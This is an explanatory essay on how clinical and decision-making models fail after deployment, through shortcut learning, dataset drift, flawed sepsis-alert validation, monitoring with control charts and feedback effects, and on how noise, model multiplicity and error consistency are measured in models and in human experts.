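In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the outcome in its training data but not elsewhere. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* mentions scanner artefacts and data embedded in image files as such cues. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, a model may learn to recognise that machine's images instead of the disease. Testing on other patients from the same hospital won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works for them too.

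*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a closely related failure in a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. During development, the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. On 523 kidneys from new patients, the model's AUROC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney.

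The new patients were younger, and the balance of left and right kidneys had changed. Both differences were statistically significant, but adding age and side to the model raised its AUROC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the training pictures were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new pictures to JPEG raised the AUROC to about 0.85.

Kwong and colleagues call this dataset drift. The model's output depended on the file format, which has nothing to do with kidneys. This is the same kind of weakness as a shortcut, though not a shortcut in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that the format predicted obstruction in training. Correcting the format didn't fully fix the decisions. At the threshold the researchers had set, the model still flagged roughly 70% of the kidneys without an obstruction, compared with 31% in development.

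### Testing at other hospitals

External validation tests a model on cases from outside the setting where it was developed, and temporal validation tests it on cases from a later period. Models usually do worse on these tests than on the developer's own. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter had their AUROC fall by at least 0.1. Chance alone would make about half of them look slightly worse, so the large losses are more worrying. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-lesion competition fell from 82.0% to 58.8% in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) on more varied images.

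The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, when hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. The published totals give these counts:

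| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group an alert is most likely to help.

The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of this gap comes from how the model was tested rather than from differences between patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong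 and the disagreement was about how to define sepsis and its timing.

The timing of the data matters because a model can use clinicians' actions as a shortcut. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order is a good sign of sepsis, but it usually means that a doctor already suspects it, so an alert adds little. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that in a later evaluation, using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss.

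### Later versions of the Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

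| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones. The new version also beat the old one in all four systems, where the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But results still differed greatly between systems, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission, and that specialist centres such as Michigan have more complex patients.

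The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Assuming the model caught none of them, its sensitivity there was about 42%.

In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues tested a version that the Boston hospitals had not adjusted. At a threshold of 25, it caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 by the usual method, which uses only each patient's highest score. It was 0.62 when the researchers instead judged scores throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

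The usual method overstates the model's performance in several ways. For patients with sepsis, it ignores false alarms from more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis tend to have much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days), which leaves less time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the alert for eight hours after each warning, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A hospital that changed its evaluation method between two evaluations could therefore easily mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

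### Silent trials

The Boston hospitals were running the model silently, meaning it scored patients as they arrived but clinicians didn't see the scores. A silent trial uses live data, which is how Kwong and colleagues discovered their problem with file formats. Because nobody acts on the scores, they also don't affect patients' outcomes. But a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

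*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running these trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variation in how researchers conduct them. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers models that predict when hospital patients will get worse. Silent evaluations of these models lasted from two weeks to ten months. Two weeks would give the hypothetical hospital about 250 sepsis cases, enough for a reasonable estimate of overall sensitivity, but wouldn't cover a change of season. Only two of the groups in that review evaluated their models with the same measures before and after launch.

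Hospitals also find it hard to run a silent trial once they depend on an alert. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the four health systems needed them for patient care.

### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

After launch, a lender may wait years to learn who defaults, and a hospital may have to review charts to find out who had sepsis. The model's inputs and scores are available immediately, so monitoring usually starts with them. Hospital staff can track patients' average age and temperature, the share of missing blood tests, the spread of scores and the share of patients who trigger an alert.

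*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the time COVID-19 arrived. Hospitals also had fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled planned operations. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the drop in patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the increase came from a rise to 1,363 alerts a day. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct warnings about sicker patients.

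The share of patients flagged is a poor guide to how serious a change is. In the hypothetical hospital, when sepsis falls from 5% to 2% of patients, the positive predictive value halves, but the share flagged falls only from 13.5% to 11.4%. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% instead, the share flagged falls to 13.0%, a drop that could easily occur by chance in a month with 10,000 patients.

Automated methods can compare many features at once. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate monitoring a model that predicts death within two weeks. The method tests whether the model's outputs for two sets of patients could have come from the same distribution. It detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart damage, but it did detect one when a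 hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. It also found a shift in April 2020 when it used a 14-day window, but none when it compared the whole pandemic period.

Overall accuracy can hide the harm from such shifts. After a change in the use of BNP, one of those blood tests, the Toronto model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that hospitals often rely on average figures, which clinicians check manually and only occasionally.

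Monitoring without labels also raises alarms about harmless changes. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and the average age of 10,000 patients rises by seven months, the rise is about three standard errors, yet the sepsis alert may work as well as ever. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing methods for offering no guarantee against such false alarms. Missing a harmful change is worse, and nothing calculated from the inputs alone can detect a change in their relation to sepsis if the inputs themselves look the same.

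### Control charts and small numbers

Once the diagnoses arrive, the hospital can plot the alert's sensitivity on a control chart, which marks how far a figure should vary by chance. With 500 ill patients a month and a sensitivity of 80%, the alert should catch 400 on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 9. A common rule is to investigate any figure more than three standard deviations from the expected one, which here includes any count below 373. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the alert would catch about 350, and the hospital would almost certainly notice within a month.

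A subgroup with 25 ill patients a month is much harder to monitor. The alert should catch 20 of them, with a standard deviation of 2. A fall to 70% lowers the expected number to 17.5, well within normal variation. If the hospital investigated every month with 17 or fewer, it would raise a false alarm about one month in nine and still miss the fall about half the time. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, it would investigate only when the number fell below 14, and would take almost two years on average to detect the change.

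Adding up evidence over several months works better. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of shortfalls. Each month a small allowance is subtracted so that chance variation doesn't build up, and the total never goes below zero. Suppose the alert catches 18, 17, 19, 16 and 17 of the 25 patients in five successive months. With an allowance of 1.25, the total goes from 0.75 to 2.5, 2.25, 5 and 6.75. If the hospital has set a limit of 6, it will investigate in the fifth month, although no single month was alarming. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several research projects that use such charts for medical AI.

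Fixed triggers should also be set according to the number of cases. An example monitoring plan in *SMART* requires a new validation if AUROC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. If that means 10% of the usual rate, a hospital expecting 150 sepsis cases among 3,000 patients in a quarter would set off the trigger by chance about once every five quarters, while a hospital with ten times as many patients would almost never do so.

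Some AI systems replace the people whose judgments would supply the labels for monitoring. If software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, auditors have no second opinion to compare with its reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays. The sample would have to be large. If one in 200 of the X-rays that the software calls normal actually shows disease, a sample of 500 will contain 2.5 errors on average, and about 8% of such samples will contain none.

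### When a good alert looks wrong

An effective sepsis alert can appear less accurate than it is. Suppose nurses respond to every alert, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 200 of the 400 patients the alert correctly flags. The hospital's records will list those 200 as false alarms.

| | Without treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 500 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 66.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 29.6% | 14.8% |

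On a control chart, this looks much like the failing alert in the earlier examples, and a hospital might switch off the alert while it was preventing 200 cases of sepsis a month. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), shows by simulation how large the effect can be. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and positive predictive value about 65% too low, in relative terms.

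Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would solve the measurement problem, but it could harm those patients once the alert has become part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, (200 + 200)/1,350 gives the original 29.6%. However, the hospital must know how well the treatment works. An estimate of 100 prevented cases would give 22.2%, and an estimate of 300 would give 37.0%. The method worked well in simulations, but it applies only when a system makes a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient and influences care only through its alerts.

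An alert can also inflate its own measured accuracy. In the study of four health systems, part of the definition of sepsis was that a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt these orders and so turn a doubtful case into a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but consider it less likely because sepsis rates hadn't changed significantly and the hospitals had already been using the earlier version.

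### Retraining

The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but the model's own alerts have influenced those data. If treatment halves the risk for the patient with a score of 22%, then 11% of similar patients who trigger an alert will develop sepsis. A model retrained on their records will learn a risk of 11%, which is below the 15% threshold. The alerts for these patients will stop, and their risk will return to 22%. After the next retraining, the alerts will start again. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording treatment and estimating what would have happened without it, but they need to know how effective the treatment is. Lenders who retrain their models also face the problem of selective labels.

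Developers must also decide how much old data to use when retraining. In the hypothetical hospital, records from the last seven days would contain only about 117 cases of sepsis, while records from the last five years might describe patients and tests unlike the current ones. Subasri and colleagues compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever their method detected a shift, using either recent records or everything to date. They report that retraining in response to detected shifts significantly improved performance during the pandemic. They simulated this with records from 2010 to 2020, so the study doesn't show how well the approach would work in a live system.

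*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospitals find the cause of a decline in performance before retraining, and that they be able to return to the previous version. In the kidney study, changing the file format recovered most of the lost AUROC without retraining. Test results from the old model don't apply to a retrained one. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes checking each prediction against its outcome as cases come in, so that monitoring also validates the model.

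It isn't clear how often deployed systems deteriorate. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns against treating this as the share of medical tools that will degrade. The recent evaluations of the Epic model compare its performance across hospitals rather than over time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine use.

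### How human experts cope with change

Even less is known about how well doctors or loan officers adjust to similar changes. *Advances in and the Applicability of Machine Learning-Based Screening and Early Detection* asserts that practitioners can adapt subconsciously, while models need monitoring and regular updates. Such adaptation is plausible when the change is obvious. A doctor who hears about a new virus can consider it the same day, without waiting for thousands of labelled cases. It is less plausible when nobody has announced the change, such as when a thermometer starts reading too high.

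The nurses at Michigan noticed within about four weeks of the first COVID-19 admission that the alert was sounding too often. This shows the value of listening to staff, but a large rise in alerts is easier to notice than a rise in missed cases. The episode also doesn't show whether the nurses' own judgements of patients remained accurate. To test that, researchers would have to give clinicians and a model the same charts from before and after a change, then compare their answers with the eventual diagnoses. Experiments with distorted images test a narrower ability than this would.

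Clinicians face the same feedback problem as the model. When a doctor treats a patient early and the patient stays well, the doctor doesn't learn whether the treatment prevented sepsis or the patient was never going to develop it.

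## Measuring how much decisions vary when nothing relevant changes

A system's decisions can vary even when its cases haven't changed. Whether algorithms can remove such noise, as Sunstein argues, depends on what an evaluator holds constant. There are three separate tests:

- Repetition: give the system exactly the same input again.
- Rewording: change the wording, order or format of the input but none of the relevant facts.
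- Retraining: replace the model with another that is equally accurate.

The hypothetical sepsis alert passes the repetition test automatically. Its formula is fixed, so a chart that scores 22% today will score 22% tomorrow. It could still fail the other two tests. The kidney model that Kwong and colleagues studied became no better than guessing when its images were in a different file format.

### How much people vary

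Researchers measure noise in human judgment by asking several professionals to judge the same cases independently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters set prices for the same realistic cases. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, which is the gap between quotes of $725 and $1,275. Nobody had seen these differences because the company usually gave each customer to a single underwriter.

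*Noise* also discusses a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for 16 hypothetical cases. The judges all agreed on whether to imprison the defendant in only three cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. About half of the variance in sentences for the same case arose because some judges were harsher overall. The rest arose because judges who were equally harsh on average disagreed about particular cases.

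Both studies compared different people, so neither measures how often a professional would repeat their own decision. Their closest equivalent for machines is the retraining test, because it compares different models.

### Repeating the same input

Large language models often fail the repetition test, because they usually pick each word at random according to probabilities they have computed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from such variation. Statisticians traditionally split error into squared bias and variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to every question, so variance here is the squared noise in one model's answers to the same question. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

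error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Both parts are added up over all the questions before the division.

Suppose two systems each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets seven questions in ten right on every run and the other three wrong on every run. Its variance is zero, and so is its error-incoherence. System B gets every question right on seven runs in ten. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its average on each question is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%. Taking the majority answer from nine runs would raise System B's accuracy to 90% and do nothing for System A. (For multiple-choice questions the researchers mainly used a version based on logarithms, but the squared version showed similar patterns.)

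The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so they divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Long reasoning may cause the inconsistency, or a model may reason for longer on runs where its answers are already unstable. The study did not investigate the mechanism.

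Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed the same rise on hard general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not. A rise doesn't mean a model has become less reliable. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, total error falls from 0.30 to 0.11, yet error-incoherence rises from 33% to 55%. Evaluators should therefore report total error alongside error-incoherence.

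The exam results also mix repetition with rewording, because the researchers varied the example questions in the prompt between runs. Lukassen and colleagues more recently tested exact repetition by asking language models to choose the better of two responses to a question, then sending the same prompt again. On a set of mostly real user requests, five models from 2026 repeated between 91% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 98% (GPT-6.1 Sol) of their verdicts.

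### Changing something irrelevant

In that study, Lukassen and colleagues mainly tested the eight typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. They sent 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once. The alterations included swapping the order of the two responses, adding a claim that most people preferred the worse one, and rewriting a response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

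A judge that changes its verdicts at random will look sensitive to any alteration. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on plain repetition from the share that changed after an alteration, and called the difference the "excess". It slightly understates the effect for inconsistent judges. If chance reverses 10 verdicts in 100 and an alteration reverses 20, about two verdicts will be reversed by both and end up where they started. That leaves 26 changes, against 10 on repetition, so the excess is 16 instead of 20.

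In the table, the "repeated" column gives the percentage of verdicts that changed when the researchers sent the same prompt again. The next four columns give the excess per 100 verdicts. The last column gives the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. The "repeated" and ECE figures come from the set of mostly real user requests.

| | Repeated | Order | Majority | Tone | Mean of 12 tests | ECE |
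|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 1.8 | 8 | 20 | 37 | 10.9 | 0.08 |
| Kev 4B | 0.0 | 19 | 19 | 39 | 13.4 | 0.10 |
| Tev1 4B | 0.0 | 24 | 4 | 25 | 11.7 | 0.09 |
| Solar Decide | 9.5 | 15 | 3 | 24 | 7.8 | 0.25 |
| D1 | 0.2 | 12 | 7 | 35 | 11.7 | 0.07 |
| Perplexity Decider | 0.0 | 8 | 26 | 29 | 11.2 | 0.07 |
| Clef | 0.0 | 14 | 27 | 29 | 11.8 | 0.18 |
| Clef Flash | 0.0 | 19 | 12 | 27 | 10.6 | 0.21 |

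Five of the eight models repeated every verdict when given an identical prompt, but all eight changed many verdicts when the order or tone changed, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. Clef Flash is the clearest example of why an evaluator needs both tests. Its verdicts never changed when the prompt was identical, but 9% of them changed when the researchers moved the same text into different fields of the request.

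Subtracting the changes due to chance also affects comparisons between kinds of model. Judged only by how many verdicts stayed the same after an alteration, the typical typed model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests. After the subtraction, it was more robust in only three. Order hardly affected the 2026 language models, with an excess of at most 6, but tone affected them about as much as it affected the typed models.

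The results for tone need some caution, because a rewording test is valid only if the change is irrelevant. When the better response took on an emotional tone, the typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both responses in this test reached the right answer, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. A language model had rewritten it to sound angry or afraid, which may have made it less clear. The same rewrites tended to mislead almost every judge, as would also happen if some of the rewrites really were worse. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgements of the same items could settle the question. This doubt doesn't apply to the effect of order, because swapping two responses doesn't change the quality of either.

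Better-calibrated models were not consistently less biased. D1 had the lowest calibration error but an average excess of 11.7, compared with 7.8 for Solar Decide, which had the highest calibration error. Across the eight models, the rank correlations between measures of calibration and average excess ranged from −0.36 to 0.40 and changed sign between the two sets of questions. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. Solar Decide's random changes also make its biases harder to detect, which complicates the comparison. Still, there is no reason to expect calibration to protect a model from bias, because a calibration test on ordinary prompts doesn't measure how the scores change when someone adds a misleading cue.

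A model's stated probability is more useful as a warning about individual cases. Apart from adding an emotional tone or a fake citation to the better response, alterations reversed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 60% but only 3% of those above 90%. So for most alterations, a second opinion on close calls would catch many of the unstable verdicts. It would help less with emotional tone, which reversed about half of even the most confident verdicts when added to the better response.

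Evaluators can remove the effect of order by asking for a verdict in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. This doubled the number of verdicts needed and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. There is no equally simple fix for other cues, although a developer can delete some of them, such as popularity counts, before giving the case to the model.

### Retraining an equally accurate model

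Some of a model's decisions may still depend on chance even if it passes the repetition and rewording tests. Developers choose a random starting point, a sample of records and many settings, and other reasonable choices would have produced a different model with similar accuracy. Researchers call this "model multiplicity".

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models that each classify 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly. On a yes-or-no decision, the models disagree on an applicant exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes are statistically independent, they disagree on about 180 applicants (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000). If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 200, or 20%, which is the maximum. The bank could report 90% accuracy for either model, but its choice could change the decision for up to 200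 applicants.

The share of people who get conflicting answers can be much larger when more models are compared. If ten models are each 90% accurate and every applicant is misclassified by exactly one of them, any two models agree on 80% of applicants, but there is no applicant on whom all ten agree. Evaluators should therefore state whether a figure measures disagreement between pairs of models or the share of people who get conflicting answers from the whole set.

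*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured the share of people who received conflicting predictions from models whose error was within one percentage point of a baseline. Across eight datasets, the share ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on violent reoffending from the COMPAS dispute, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people, so the arbitrary choice of model affected African-Americans more.

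Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement in a study of RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They used records of about 17,500 releases to predict whether each person would be back in prison under a new sentence within five years. They found 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts but tended to make the same mistakes. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

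The researchers suggest that their restrictions may have helped reduce disagreement between models. They required every model to have similar gaps between groups and never to raise a prisoner's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation, which left fewer acceptable models. But *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) gives an example in which a fairness requirement increases the number of equally good models and so increases disagreement.

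Tiny differences in training can change a model's decisions. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of medical image set and model design. Within each combination, the models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

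The ultrasound figure is less alarming than it looks, because the study used only 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test cases, the main test could not distinguish models whose accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points, so some of the models counted as equally valid may have been worse. A more sensitive test, which compares two models case by case, found many more differences. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best one on this test. Before attributing disagreement to an arbitrary choice, an evaluator should check that the test set is large enough to show whether the models are equally good.

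Better models can reduce the problem. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger model, the share of stable predictions rose clearly on the two image sets where accuracy also rose clearly. On chest X-rays, accuracy and the overall share of stable predictions hardly changed, but about 5% of the images moved between the stable and unstable groups. An upgrade can therefore change which patients get an arbitrary answer even when it barely changes the averages.

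A conflicting score harms someone only if it changes what happens to them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether differences between models change the decisions of the people who use the scores.

### Averaging models or declining to decide

One response to multiplicity is to do nothing. If the disputed cases are close to the threshold, and the threshold was set with the right weights for each kind of error, either decision has a similar expected harm, so choosing arbitrarily does little extra harm on average. Creel and Hellman, whose argument Lockfisch and colleagues discuss, hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients do have such a right. A prisoner who would have had a lower risk rating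 under 40 of 78 equally good models also has a reasonable complaint, whatever the average harm.

Averaging the scores of many models makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging repeated answers from o4-mini reduces variance but not bias. The main objection to averaging is that the result is harder to explain. A prisoner or a lawyer can check a single model that adds up points for a list of facts, but can hardly check the average of dozens of such models.

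Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who faces the penalty. Each score still comes from a single model that people can inspect. Compared with ordinary single models trained on the same records, this rule reduced the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17.0% to 31.1%. Among the people released in 2019, that means roughly 200 fewer people wrongly flagged and nearly 80 more reoffenders missed. Raising the threshold could probably achieve much of this. The training records also contained far more reoffenders than the test group, which favours any rule that lowers scores. Which score to use also depends on the decision, because a hospital that wanted to give patients the benefit of the doubt would use the highest sepsis score.

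Another option is to abstain when models disagree and refer the case to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten models that gave a diagnosis only when all members agreed. These diagnoses were more often correct, and in most image sets two such groups agreed with each other more often than two single models did. On X-rays, however, some errors remained because every model made them.

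Adding models to a group that must be unanimous can increase the number of referrals but never reduce it. With all 78 of the RisCanvi models, about 30% of prisoners would need a separate assessment. People would make those assessments, and the underwriters and judges in *Noise* disagreed widely about the same cases. Referral could therefore replace an arbitrary choice between models with an arbitrary choice between assessors. It is worthwhile if the assessors have information that the models lack, or if several of them judge each case independently. Lockfisch and colleagues did not test whether specialists would do better on the images on which their models disagreed.

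## Comparing machine and human errors on the same cases

Referring a disputed case to a person helps only if people tend to be right where the machine is wrong. Overall accuracy can't show whether they are. COMPAS and lay people were each right about roughly two-thirds of defendants, but they may have misjudged mostly the same defendants or mostly different ones.

The statement that machines "err differently" from people can mean three things:

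- They fail on different cases. A doctor misjudges one patient and the machine misjudges another.
- They give different wrong answers. Both misdiagnose the same patient, but the doctor says flu and the machine says a broken ankle.
- They fail for different reasons. Both say flu, the doctor because she has seen flu all week and the machine because of the chart's file format.

To find out whether an AI system and a human fail on different cases, an evaluator has to give both the same cases and record whether each answered correctly. Comparing their wrong answers also requires a task with at least three possible answers, because if both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer.

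The reasons behind errors are the hardest to establish. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same list. Identical errors therefore don't prove that two decision-makers reason alike. Better evidence comes from changing one feature of the cases, such as the file format, and seeing whether people and the machine respond the same way.

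### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues measure whether two decision-makers fail on the same cases with error consistency. This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to right and wrong answers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two decision-makers "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, they agree by chance on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. If both are 90% accurate, this share is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. The table shows what different levels of agreement would mean over 1,000 cases if each decision-maker gets 100 wrong.

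| Observed agreement | Both wrong | Only one wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| 84% | 20 | 160 | 0.11 |
| 94% | 70 | 60 | 0.67 |

Agreement of 84% is barely above chance, and four-fifths of each decision-maker's errors are on cases that the other gets right.

A difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. Suppose a machine is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 70%. Even if the doctor makes every mistake the machine makes, she is also wrong in another 20% of cases, so kappa is only 0.41.

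Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. If two decision-makers each get 4 of 100 cases wrong, kappa is −0.04 if they share none of those errors, 0.22 if they share one and 0.48 if they share two. An evaluator who wants a reliable figure needs many cases or harder ones.

Another problem is that mixing easy and hard cases can raise kappa. Suppose both decision-makers get every easy case right and 60% of the hard ones, with independent errors. Kappa is 0 on the hard cases alone, but it rises to 0.25 if half of all the cases are easy, because both decision-makers find the same half harder. An evaluator could easily mistake this real similarity for agreement about individual hard cases.

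Finally, kappa needs a human baseline, because people make different mistakes from one another and the same doctor may judge a chart differently on another day. If a machine and a doctor have a kappa of 0.3, the machine's mistakes are unusual when two doctors have a kappa of 0.8 with each other, but not when the doctors' kappa is also 0.3.

### Recognising distorted pictures

Most case-by-case comparisons have used pictures, because researchers can show thousands of them to people and machines and know the right answer to each. Geirhos and colleagues compared the answers of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image model, with those of ten people. The people had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and then chosen one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair".

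One set of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. In an ordinary photograph, a viewer can identify an object by either its shape or its texture. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made networks' errors on these pictures more like people's. The results were similar for line drawings, but for silhouettes, the errors of more accurate networks were more like people's.

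Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, tested 31 models on 14 sets of altered pictures, including blurred, noisy and low-contrast ones. They object to earlier studies that pooled different levels of distortion or matched them by eye, since nobody knows how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. They instead graded each distortion by how much it hurt human performance:

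1. Convert people's accuracy a into log odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out accuracies close to 100%.
2. Subtract the average log odds for undistorted pictures.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the log odds for undistorted pictures.

For example, suppose people recognise 90% of clear pictures and 60% of blurred ones, which gives log odds of 2.2 and 0.4. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the score for the blurred pictures is (0.4 − 2.2) / 0.3 = −6. A set of noisy pictures with the same score is equally hard for people, even if it looks very different.

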